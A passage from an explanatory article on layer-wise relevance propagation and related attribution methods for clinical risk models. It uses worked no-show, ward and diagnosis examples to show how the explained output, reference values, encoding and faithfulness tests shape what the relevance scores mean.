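| No-show probability minus 0.5 | −0.453 | −0.453 | higher no-show risk |

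The last row follows Bach and colleagues, who subtract 0.5 from a probability before explaining it, so that the explained output is negative whenever the logit is. Among later studies, Arras and colleagues start from the raw class score and Horst and colleagues remove the final softmax layer first, while Yang and colleagues start from the probability. A display therefore has to state which output its scores explain, for example "scores for the no-show logit; plus raises the risk".

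Even when relevance starts from the logit, a score can have the wrong sign if the software leaves biases out of the total. In the ward model, a patient with low albumin, a normal pulse and no physiotherapy has a logit of −2 and a risk of 12%. Low albumin adds 1 to the logit and the bias subtracts 3. Without the bias, the total is 1 and all of it comes from albumin, so albumin is assigned the whole logit and scores −2. But low albumin raises this patient's risk, which would be 4.7% if albumin were normal. If the software includes the bias in the total, albumin's score is positive.

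### Evidence for two classes at once

A network that chooses among several classes has one logit for each, and a variable can raise more than one of them. Suppose that a network distinguishes pneumonia from a urinary infection, and that a patient has a fever and a cough:

| Variable | Pneumonia logit | Urinary infection logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Cough | 3 | 0 | 3 |
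| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Fever has a positive score for both diagnoses. With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the logits. That difference is 2 here, which gives pneumonia a probability of 88%. Without the fever, the difference would be 3 and the probability 95%, so fever lowers the probability of pneumonia even though its score for pneumonia is +2. Explaining the difference instead of the pneumonia logit gives fever a score of −1 and cough a score of +3, which have the right signs and add up to 2.

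A variable can have a large score for every class without affecting any probability, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). Two training runs could therefore produce networks whose probabilities are identical for a given patient and similar patients, but whose logits have very different explanations.

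*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect in a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contribute positively to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributes negatively to the log-odds of that class, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because evidence for a locomotive makes "passenger car" less probable. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits. A network with a single logit, like the no-show network, needs no conversion because its logit is already the log-odds.

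The problem can be severe in image networks. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied LRP to three standard networks, using the positive-only rule in all layers above the first. The heatmaps for a network's three most probable classes were almost identical, and a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked nearly the same. They attribute this to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for the rival classes from the map for the target class, then sets negative values to zero. The result shows what favours the target over its rivals, but not what favours the rivals.

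With more than two classes, the contrastive score depends on how the rivals are weighted. Suppose there is a third diagnosis, a gallbladder infection, whose logit is 0 and doesn't respond to either symptom. If both rivals count equally, fever's contrastive score for pneumonia is 2 − (3 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If they are weighted in proportion to their probabilities, the urinary infection gets a weight of 0.95 and the score is −0.86. The negative sign is correct, because the fever lowers the probability of pneumonia from 91% to 88%. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) similarly objects that the equal penalties in contrastive LRP can reduce a neuron's relevance to zero.

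Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested probability weighting with gradient-based methods rather than LRP, using bird photographs in which the runner-up species had a probability above 10%. Between the two leading species, the runner-up's probability averaged 28.8%. The researchers then blurred everything except the regions with positive scores for the runner-up. With the method Grad-CAM, this raised the average to 46.1% when the regions were chosen by explaining the logit and to 75.9% when they were chosen by the weighted contrast.

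Researchers still disagree about which output to explain, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), a study of tumour typing, recommends logits because the gradient of the probability contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.25 at 50% but 0.001 at 99.9%, so the most confident predictions would get the faintest explanations. The log-odds avoids both problems, so it is the best default for a clinical display with competing diagnoses.

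A contrastive score is useful only to a reader who is making the same comparison, though. The −1 for fever is correct for a doctor choosing between the two infections, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know whether the patient has an infection at all.

### Large scores behind a modest prediction

A moderate risk can come from weak evidence or from strong evidence in both directions. The patient at 73% has scores of 4, 1.5 and −4.5, which sum to a logit of only 1 although their absolute values total 10. A patient aged 50 or under with a recently booked Friday appointment has a similar risk, 82%, but only one non-zero score, 1.5 for Friday.

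For the patient at 73%, the prediction depends on the balance between a long lead time and age, so the manager has reason to check both entries. If a clerk entered the wrong booking date and the lead time was short, correcting the date lowers the predicted risk from 73% to 4.7%.

Common display choices hide such conflicts. A list of the strongest reasons for a no-show would include lead time and Friday but omit age, whose score of −4.5 is the largest in magnitude. Showing the scores as percentages of the prediction would give 400%, 150% and −450%, which few readers could interpret. Scores are also often rescaled. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, fits its heatmaps into the range from −1 to 1. If software divides each patient's scores by the largest in magnitude, a patient's only score, 1.5 for Friday,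 gets the same full colour as another patient's −4.5 for age.

The amount of conflict also depends on the propagation rule. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, the patient at 73% has 2.8 units of evidence instead of 10. The display can show that the network combined opposing factors, but the number of units does not measure a property of the patient.

Scores can also cancel out when researchers pool them across patients. A variable that scores 2 for half the patients and −2 for the rest averages zero and looks irrelevant. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, but this discards the direction of the influence, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026). A summary for a clinic should give the positive and negative scores separately.

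### A score is not the effect of removing a variable

It is tempting to read a score of −4.5 for being over 50 as "without this, the logit would be 4.5 higher". For the patient at 73%, setting A to 0 raises the logit from 1 to 4.5, an increase of only 3.5. The effect of removing a variable, which researchers call its leave-one-out or occlusion score, is the output with the variable minus the output without it. Here it is next to the LRP scores for both patients:

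| Variable | Score (73% risk) | Removal effect | Score (4.7% risk) | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 50 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | −3 | −4.5 |

The score for age overstates the removal effect for one patient and understates it for the other. For the patient at 73%, the score extends the current slope to A = 0. But h₂, which is 3A − 1 for this patient, reaches zero when A is one third, and the ReLU keeps it there. The last third of the change therefore has no effect through h₂, which accounts for the difference of 1 between the score and the removal effect.

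For the patient at 4.7%, being over 50 activates h₂ and cancels the effect of Friday on h₁. If the patient were 50 or younger, h₁ would rise to 1 and add 1.5 to the logit. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns no relevance to an inactive neuron, so the score for being over 50 includes only the effect through h₂.

Samek and colleagues show in their review that LRP scores equal removal effects in a linear model without a bias. In other networks, conservation usually prevents them from matching. For the patient with a predicted risk of 73%, the removal effects add up to 2 but the logit is 1, so no method whose scores add up to the logit could reproduce those effects.

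The gap between an input's relevance score and the effect of removing it widens when the network multiplies inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, are multiplied to get 24. Setting any of them to zero makes the result zero, so each has a removal effect of 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6, although the result is the same. In the paper's tests on a language model that classified film reviews, conservative propagation, which sends no relevance through the attention weights, matched the removal effects better than AttnLRP did.

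A hospital computer can easily compute removal effects directly for a risk model with a few dozen inputs, because the network has to run only one extra time for each variable. The usual objection is that this is slower than LRP. On one image network, Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP explanations per second but only 2.4 by occlusion. If clinicians want to know what the prediction would be without a finding, the display should show them that number instead of an LRP score. The number would still describe only the model's response, not what happens to a patient after treatment.

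### Coefficients, slopes and changing signs

An LRP score resembles a regression coefficient multiplied by the patient's value, so a score and a coefficient can have opposite signs. Suppose a regression uses albumin's distance from the average as an input, with a coefficient of −0.5. A patient two units below the average gets a contribution of −0.5 × −2 = +1. The coefficient is negative because higher albumin lowers the risk, and the contribution is positive because this patient's low albumin raises it. A clinician who mistook the score for a coefficient would think that higher albumin raises the risk.

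Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient, a coefficient that holds only near one patient's values and whose sign can differ from the LRP score's. Higgs and colleagues compared gradients with LRP scores on a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, three equations that weather researchers use as a simple model of chaos. The gradients' correlation with the scores from LRP and gradient × input was between −0.08 and 0.02, but it rose to as much as 0.35 when the researchers ignored the signs. Many inputs were negative because they were measured as differences from the average, and multiplying a gradient by a negative input reverses its sign.

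A variable that scores zero can still matter for the patient's future risk. For the patient with a predicted risk of 4.7%, lead time scores zero because the clinic booked the appointment recently. If the clinic moved the appointment to a Friday months away, the predicted risk would be 73%. Managers deciding what to change need this new prediction, which they can get by running the network with the new date.

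In a network, unlike a regression without interaction terms, the same value of a variable can count for the outcome in one patient and against it in another. Take another invented no-show network, in which C is 1 for a routine check-up and 0 for a first visit:

h₁ = ReLU(L − C)

h₂ = ReLU(L + C − 1)

logit = 2h₁ − 2h₂

With a short lead time, the logit is 0 for both kinds of appointment. A long lead time raises the logit to 2 for a first visit and lowers it to −2 for a check-up, and the LRP scores for lead time are 2 and −2. The network might have learned that patients forget first visits booked long ago but plan around their regular check-ups. A single coefficient for lead time would average these two effects and could be near zero.

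A change in the sign of a feature's relevance score between patients can be a real finding about the model, but it can also have other causes. If the backward pass starts from the probability, the signs flip whenever the logit changes sign. If the software measures inputs relative to an average, high and low readings get opposite signs even in a linear model. A manager can rule out both causes by comparing relevance scores for the no-show logit between two patients with the same lead time.

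## What a score is measured against

Under the basic, ε, γ and αβ rules, an input's share of a neuron's relevance depends on its value times a weight. An input with a value of 0 therefore gets a score of 0, unless the software also gives it part of a bias. This makes zero the reference value, meaning the value these rules treat as "no contribution". Depending on how the developers coded the data, zero can mean an average patient, an absent diagnosis or a drug not given.

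The choice of reference is easy to overlook. In *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020) used LRP to explain a network that classifies tissue as cancerous or healthy from gene activity. They chose LRP partly because it "does not need reference inputs", and they thought such inputs were hard to justify for gene activity. But LRP still used a reference, an activity of zero on whatever scale the data had. This may have done little harm in their case, since other attribution methods gave similar results.

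Even a simple weighted sum has no single correct explanation, as the climate researchers Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline*. The usual one gives each variable its weight times its value. The complete formula is

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reference value, and the usual version sets rᵢ to zero.

### One breathing rate, four scores

Suppose that a ward model has a single input, the respiratory rate in breaths per minute, and that its logit is 0.1 × (rate − 20). A patient breathing 16 times a minute has a logit of −0.4 and a predicted risk of 40%. The developers can enter the rate in several forms and adjust the weight and bias to match, so that every patient's prediction stays the same:

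| Form of the input | Patient's value | Weight | Score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 16 | 0.1 | +1.6 | −2 |
| Rescaled so that 10 to 40 becomes 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 3 | +0.6 | −1 |
| Standardised (mean 20, standard deviation 5) | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Standardised (mean 14, standard deviation 5) | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

A nurse who sees +1.6 would find the breathing rate concerning, while one who sees −0.4 would find it reassuring. Both scores are correct for their reference values. The first compares the patient with someone who isn't breathing, and the third with the average patient on this ward. The last uses the average of a healthier group, which the developers might have used if they trained the model elsewhere.

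The theory behind LRP requires a reference point where the explained function is zero, but the function generally isn't zero at an input of zero, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes. In the first row, a rate of 0 gives a logit of −2, which is attributed to the bias.

Leaving the bias out of the total doesn't solve the problem. It would give −0.4 in every row, but only because the model has no other variable to receive part of the logit. Suppose the model also adds 0.5 for patients on oxygen, as this patient is, so the logit is 0.1. Without the bias, the scores for breathing and oxygen are 0.08 and 0.02 on raw values, but −0.4 and 0.5 on standardised values.

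In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the first-layer biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, but LRP and gradient × input produced different heatmaps for them. When they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. Someone could therefore plant a false reason in an explanation without changing any prediction.

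A shift in the input values can also make the decisive part of an input disappear from the explanation. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network to judge whether circular or square frames cover more of an image. Frame pixels were 1 and background pixels were 0. After a shift of −1, the frames were 0 and the background was −1. Most LRP rules then gave the body of each frame no relevance and highlighted only its outline, although the task was to compare areas. A new network trained on the shifted images gave similar results.

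### Categories and absent findings

With one-hot encoding, only the active category can receive a score. Suppose a no-show model has one 0/1 variable for each weekday, and only Friday affects the prediction. The screen for a Monday appointment can show a score for Monday, but it can never show "not a Friday" as a reason.

The score for Monday isn't fixed either. These three sets of weights all give a logit of 0 on Fridays and −1 on other days:

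| Weight, Monday to Thursday | Weight, Friday | Bias | Score for a Monday patient | Score for a Friday patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Training could produce any of them. The manager reads in the first version that Friday raises the risk and reads in the second that Monday lowers it, although the models are identical.

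A single 0/1 variable for sex has a similar problem. If 1 means male and the weight is 0.8, the display shows +0.8 for men and nothing for women. If 1 means female, the same model has a weight of −0.8 and a larger bias, and the display shows −0.8 for women and nothing for men. Someone checking the displays for unequal treatment would find sex listed as a reason only for men or only for women, depending on the coding.

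An absence can receive a relevance score if it has its own input variable. This is presumably why the absence of neoadjuvant treatment was the most frequent reason for antihormone therapy in the study by Yang and colleagues.

### Missing and filled-in values

A missing treatment can raise a patient's predicted risk and still get a score of 0. Suppose a model that predicts blood clots has a logit of 1 − 0.5 × dose of an anticoagulant. For a patient on a dose of 2, the drug gets a score of −1. A patient on no anticoagulant has a higher predicted risk, but the drug's score is 0 and the whole logit of 1 is attributed to the bias. The display can show that the drug lowers a treated patient's predicted risk, but it can't show that an untreated patient lacks the drug, which a nurse or doctor could correct. If the hospital's software also enters 0 when nobody recorded the dose, the display can't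 distinguish an untreated patient from an incomplete record.

Developers often replace missing measurements with the average, and how this affects the score depends on the scaling. If the respiratory rate in the ward model is missing and the software enters 20, the raw version gives it a score of +2, so a measurement that nobody took looks like strong evidence of deterioration. In the version standardised to a mean of 20, the filled-in value becomes 0 and scores 0, exactly like a real measurement of 20. Entering 0 in the raw version is worse. The logit falls to −2 and the predicted risk to 12%, because a rate of 0 means the patient is not breathing, yet the respiratory rate still scores 0.

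In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) applied LRP to a model of survival in 15,726 cancer patients, with 350 variables per patient. To distinguish missing values from zeros, they encoded each variable that had gaps as a pair, (x, 1 − x), and each missing value as (0, 0). A 0/1 finding is then (1, 0) when present and (0, 1) when absent, so an absence can also receive a relevance score. In one patient, the absence of liver metastases counted as favourable.

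For a standardised measurement, this coding changes the reference from the average to "not measured". Suppose the respiratory-rate model uses the pair with weights 0.6 and 0.1 and a bias of −0.1. The patient at −0.8 has the pair (−0.8, 1.8), which scores −0.48 and +0.18. These sum to −0.3, the difference between this patient's logit of −0.4 and the logit of −0.1 for a patient whose rate is missing. This comparison may not be neutral, because staff tend to measure more often when they are worried. A missing value always scores 0, so a model that should treat a missing test as informative needs a separate variable for it.

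### Numbers and categories in one list

Zero also means different things for different kinds of input, which may be why Yang and colleagues found the scores from mixed inputs hard to explain. For a standardised age, zero means the average age, while for a diagnosis it means the patient doesn't have it. Ranking both in one list therefore means comparing the patient with an imaginary person of average age who has none of the recorded findings.

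Yang and colleagues converted their numerical inputs into bands, dividing age into thirds of almost equal size and the tumour measurements at clinical thresholds. The threshold for oestrogen receptors was 20% positive cells, because a lower percentage can point toward chemotherapy. For Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells, it was 30%, above which a tumour is often growing fast. A zero for any input then meant that the patient wasn't in that category.

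Banding discards information before the network is trained, so it affects the predictions as well as the display. A tumour with 21% receptor-positive cells falls into the same band as one with 95%, but a different band from one with 19%. The bands are also one-hot variables, so they have the same ambiguity as the weekday example.

Narrower bands lose less information. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) sorts each laboratory result into one of ten percentile bands, based on a database of 75 million patients. But the top band still groups a value at the 91st percentile with the most extreme results, which are often the ones that matter in medicine.

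Mixed inputs can still give useful results. Keyl and colleagues kept standardised numbers alongside 0/1 diagnoses. They plotted each variable's scores against its values, and the slopes agreed closely with the coefficients of a standard survival regression (a correlation of 0.85). This is good evidence about how the scores change with the values, but little evidence about the reference. In a linear model, moving the reference shifts all of a variable's scores by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged.

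### Explicit references

Integrated gradients and SHAP require the user to choose a reference. In the respiratory-rate model, both give −0.4 if the reference is 20 breaths per minute, whether the input is raw or standardised, as long as the software converts the reference along with the patient's value. Both methods can also give a score to the absence of a feature. One patient in the earlier ward model has a fast pulse, low albumin and a logit of 2. If the reference is the same patient just back from physiotherapy, whose logit is 0, both methods give +2 to the absence of physiotherapy and nothing to the pulse or albumin. With the all-zero reference used earlier, the pulse got 3.5 and albumin 1.5.

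Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the reference matters in a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. For 2022 it gave 15.4 °C. They explained this number with four references:

| Reference map | Network's output | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C |
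| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C |

The tropics and subtropics had most of the relevance when the reference was the zero map, because they are warm. When the reference was 1850–1880, eastern Asia and the Himalayas were among the most important regions, although the Himalayas had little relevance with the zero map. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. Two methods may therefore give different explanations for a patient only because they compare the patient with different people.

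In a linear model, a variable's SHAP score is its weight times (the patient's value minus the background group's average). With a weight of 0.1, a respiratory rate of 16 scores −0.4 against ward patients averaging 20, but −1.0 against intensive-care patients averaging 26. Revealing one-hot variables one at a time produces impossible inputs, such as appointments on two weekdays at once or on none. Treating the weekday as a single variable avoids this.

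An explicit reference can still be a poor one. Du and colleagues use integrated gradients with a reference that replaces each medical event with a vector of zeros. This is a common choice, but it doesn't correspond to any patient. They also score each laboratory test together with its result, so a high score may reflect the result or only that someone ordered the test.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a good reference. For a photograph of a building, it is the same photograph with the building blurred and the surroundings unchanged. The clinical equivalent would be the same patient without the findings that caused the alarm.

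Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, look for the reference on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two classes, and test the idea on synthetic examples. A reference there suits choosing between two therapies better than predicting a rare outcome such as sepsis, where a patient at 50% risk is already far sicker than most. If a ward raises the alarm at 10% risk, a patient at that threshold (a logit of −2.2) would be a more useful comparison.

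### Choosing a reference for LRP

The simplest remedy is for developers to subtract the chosen reference from each input and adjust the first-layer biases so that the predictions don't change. This is the same operation that Kindermans and colleagues used in their experiment, and it requires no retraining. In the raw version of the respiratory-rate model, subtracting 20 changes the bias from −2 to 0 and the score from +1.6 to −0.4.

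Subtracting the average also works for categories. If a fifth of appointments fall on each weekday, subtracting 0.2 from every weekday variable gives "Friday" a value of −0.2 for a Monday patient. With the first set of weights in the weekday table, "not a Friday" then scores −0.2. Adding up the scores of the five weekday variables removes the ambiguity, because a Monday patient then gets −0.2 and a Friday patient +0.8 under all three sets of weights.

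Changing the reference doesn't make LRP equivalent to integrated gradients, because the basic rule still uses only the slope at the patient's values. In the ward model, the scores of 4 and 2 add up to 6, but the logits of the patient and the all-zero reference differ by only 5.

Special rules for the first layer are another option, each with a drawback for clinical data:

- **The w² rule** ignores the input's value, so shifting the data has no effect, but changing the units does. If respiratory rate and oxygen feed the same neuron, as in the example above, breathing gets 4% of the neuron's relevance on raw values and 50% on standardised ones.
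- **The zᴮ rule** measures each input from whichever of its limits favours the neuron least. With limits of 10 and 40, a rate of 16 contributes 0.6 on either scale. No contribution can be negative, however, so an input can't count against a neuron.
- **The flat rule** divides relevance equally among all the inputs that feed a neuron. It passed the shift test by Mamalakis and colleagues, at the cost of a coarser picture. In a risk model where every variable feeds every first-layer neuron, it would give all the variables the same score.

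DeepLIFT, a related method, builds the reference into the backward pass. It runs the network on a reference case and on the patient's data, then explains the difference between the two outputs. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), this avoids sudden jumps that bias terms cause in the scores.

Sometimes the user wants to choose a reference for the output instead, for example to ask why a predicted hospital stay is nine days rather than the usual five. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) that subtracting five from the output isn't enough, because this changes only the last bias and leaves the input scores essentially the same. They propose either retraining a copy of the network on the difference or rewriting its last two layers so that the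 difference affects how relevance is shared.

One example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900. Each bidder gets about half the credit for the final price when it is compared with zero, but only the higher bidder gets any when it is compared with the seller's minimum of 1,000. Changing the output reference doesn't change what zero means for the inputs, so a model of hospital stays would still need a sensible zero for each patient variable.

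## Whether the scores describe the network

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed, whatever a doctor thinks of it. If a model that predicts missed appointments relies on patients' postcodes, a faithful explanation shows that. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the network's true reasons, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf point out that a strange explanation may come from a poor method or from a strange network, and the user can't tell which. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each of which checks only part of what a clinician infers from a score.

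### Tasks with a known answer

One way to check the scores is to invent a task where the designer knows which inputs decide the answer. Before applying LRP to breast cancer records, Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM on sequences of up to 32 handwritten digits. The correct answer was 1 if the sequence contained at least one zero, and 0 otherwise. After training on 10,000 sequences, the network classified 97.2% of 1,000 new ones correctly.

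The researchers then added up the relevance of the pixels in each digit and checked whether the zeros scored highest. The AUROC was 0.987, so a randomly chosen zero outscored a randomly chosen other digit about 99% of the time. In one sequence, a 6 that looked like a zero also got a high score. Yang and colleagues call this a mistake. But knowing the right answer to the task doesn't tell the designer how the network reached its answer, so the high score may well be a faithful explanation of a network that misread the digit.

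The digit test shows that LRP can locate a decisive event many steps back in a sequence. It doesn't show whether negative scores are correct, because no digit is evidence against a zero elsewhere in the sequence. In the therapy model, many variables do count against the prediction.

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) built a task in which signs matter. They simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others with known signs and strengths, and trained a transformer to predict what happens when one gene is disturbed. The LRP scores for a gene's normal activity identified the genes it regulates somewhat better than chance, but did not show whether it raises or lowers their activity.

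The network had probably not learned the signs from that input, in which case the LRP scores were accurate in not showing them. When the researchers masked the gene and ran the network again, the changes in its output hardly revealed the signs either.

### Removing the most relevant inputs

Deletion tests work on any network and need no invented task. The researcher removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each step, then repeats the process starting with the lowest-scoring. If the scores are faithful, the output should drop quickly in the first run and stay high in the second. The test result is the average output in the second run minus the average in the first, and it is about zero if the inputs are ranked at random.

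Here is the test for the no-show patient at 73% risk, with "removing" meaning setting a variable to 0:

| Scores | Order, highest first | Average logit, highest first | Average logit, lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (4, 1.5, −4.5) | lead time, Friday, over 50 | −2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Positive-only rule (0.67, 0.33, 0) | lead time, Friday, over 50 | −2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Shares by absolute size (0.4, 0.15, 0.45) | over 50, lead time, Friday | 2 | −1.17 | −3.17 |

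The test correctly rejects the last row, which makes being over 50 look like the main reason to expect a no-show. The first two rows tie, even though one gives age the largest score and the other gives it zero. Only the order of the scores affects the result, so a good result is no evidence that their sizes are right and only weak evidence that their signs are.

The usual objection to deletion tests is that they create impossible patients, such as one with a respiratory rate of 0 or an appointment on no day of the week. The training data contained no such cases, so the network's output for them may reveal little about how it predicts risk for real patients.

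In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict from discharge notes whether a patient with kidney stones would have a long hospital stay. They then wrote a note about an invented patient with chest pain and made 500 variants by masking random words. The network still put the probability of a long stay above 0.75 for 86 variants, including some that had only ten tokens left and made almost no sense. They were examining LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for such variants, but a deletion test on the same network would have the same problem.

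There are several ways to reduce it, none of them complete:

- **Shuffling** replaces a value with another patient's. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be, such as a pregnancy in a male patient.
- **Blurring** part of an image keeps its colours and removes the detail. Patient records have no obvious equivalent.
- **Retraining** the network after each removal makes incomplete records normal for the new network, but this is no longer the network that needed explaining. If pulse and breathing rate carry similar information, the new network can switch from one to the other, and a variable that the original relied on will look unimportant.

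The replacement value can also favour some methods over others. For example, a test that sets inputs to zero favours methods that use zero as their reference value.

### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the patient's data. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers makes the predictions meaningless, so a faithful explanation should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some methods produced much the same heatmap with trained or random weights. They compared these methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without a trained network.

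A second check used networks trained on randomly assigned labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still gave sensible-looking explanations of a handwritten zero when the network's predictions were no better than chance, and just two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the checks as necessary for faithfulness, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways.

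Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the weight check to LRP and found that the positive-only rule failed. Their explanation is mathematical. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second passes 40% and 60%. The explanation of class A starts with all the relevance in the first neuron, and that of class B with all of it in the second:

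| Layers passed | First neuron's share, class A | First neuron's share, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |

The gap shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, and after ten layers it is below 0.001 percentage points. The two classes then have practically the same explanation, and changing the weights near the output has almost no effect on it. The gap shrinks because each layer takes an average, and repeated averaging removes differences. Under the basic rule, shares can be negative or above 100%, so the gap can persist or grow.

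On a standard image network, the positive-only explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Even in a network with only six layers, the relevance reached nearly the same pattern whatever random values it started from. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem, but the basic rule did not. Using the basic rule near the output and the αβ rule below it helped only partly, because the last layers could change how relevant a whole region was but not which details stood out within it.

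Gu and colleagues gave a competing explanation, attributing the near-identical heatmaps they found to the pattern of active neurons. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a third explanation, that such methods show what input information the network used rather than scoring each input. If that is right, presenting their results as signed amounts on a clinical screen is misleading.

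Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied by criticising the test. The group includes several of LRP's developers. They noticed that LRP did badly when researchers used weight randomisation to rank methods, yet clearly beat gradient × input and integrated gradients when they blurred the most relevant parts of images. They give two reasons for the mismatch:

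- Noise gets a good result. The test rewards heatmaps that look different before and after randomisation, and two random heatmaps look very different. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient methods.
- Randomising the last layers leaves much of the network intact. If the first layers ignore an input, it should have no relevance before or after. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, so randomising that layer barely changes the output, and a faithful explanation should barely change either.

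Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation check can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that do. They accept that deletion tests are imperfect too, because they use implausible images, much as randomisation uses implausible networks. Their argument about ranking is convincing, but it doesn't remove the problem with the positive-only rule in deep networks, because the averaging effect follows from the rule itself, however the heatmaps are compared.

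A shallow network has too few layers for the effect to develop much. Suppose the output of the no-show network becomes −h₁ + 1.5h₂ instead of 1.5h₁ − h₂. The same patient's logit is still 1, but the positive-only scores change from 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to 0, 0 and 1. The rule therefore passes the check, even though its scores did not show the effect of age in the original network.

### How much the theory guarantees

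Supporters of LRP have cited deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that explains each neuron by comparison with a reference point, as a reason to trust the method. Sixt and Landgraf show that this comparison is valid only if the reference point is in the same linear region as the patient's data, where the gradient is constant.

The ward model does not meet this condition. The basic rule's reference point sets all inputs to zero, which gives h₂ a total of −0.5 and leaves it inactive. This is why the scores add up to more than the difference between the patient's logit and the reference's. Sixt and Landgraf found that many reference points in a small trained network also lay outside the valid region.

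They also show that the theory places few limits on the scores. If the reference points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the result is close to gradient × input. If they move with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. Suppose a neuron's relevance is c(a − r), where a is its output and r its reference point. The relevance passed to the layer below depends on the slope of this expression as a changes. With r fixed, the slope is c. If r moves half as fast as a, the slope is c/2, and if it moves twice as fast, the slope is −c. LRP scores may still be faithful, but showing this requires tests on the network.

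### An impossibility theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods can't in general support a natural reading of a positive score, which is that raising the variable would raise the risk.

Suppose two ward models use only the respiratory rate, and both have a logit of 0 at the reference rate of 20 breaths per minute. In model A, the logit rises by 0.1 for each breath per minute above 20. In model B, it rises by 0.2 per breath up to 24 and then falls by 0.1 per breath. A patient breathing 26 times a minute has a logit of 0.6 in both models, so any method whose scores add up to the difference in logit from the reference must give the respiratory rate +0.6 in both. But one more breath per minute would raise the patient's risk in model A and lower it in model B.

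The theorem generalises this example and has four premises:

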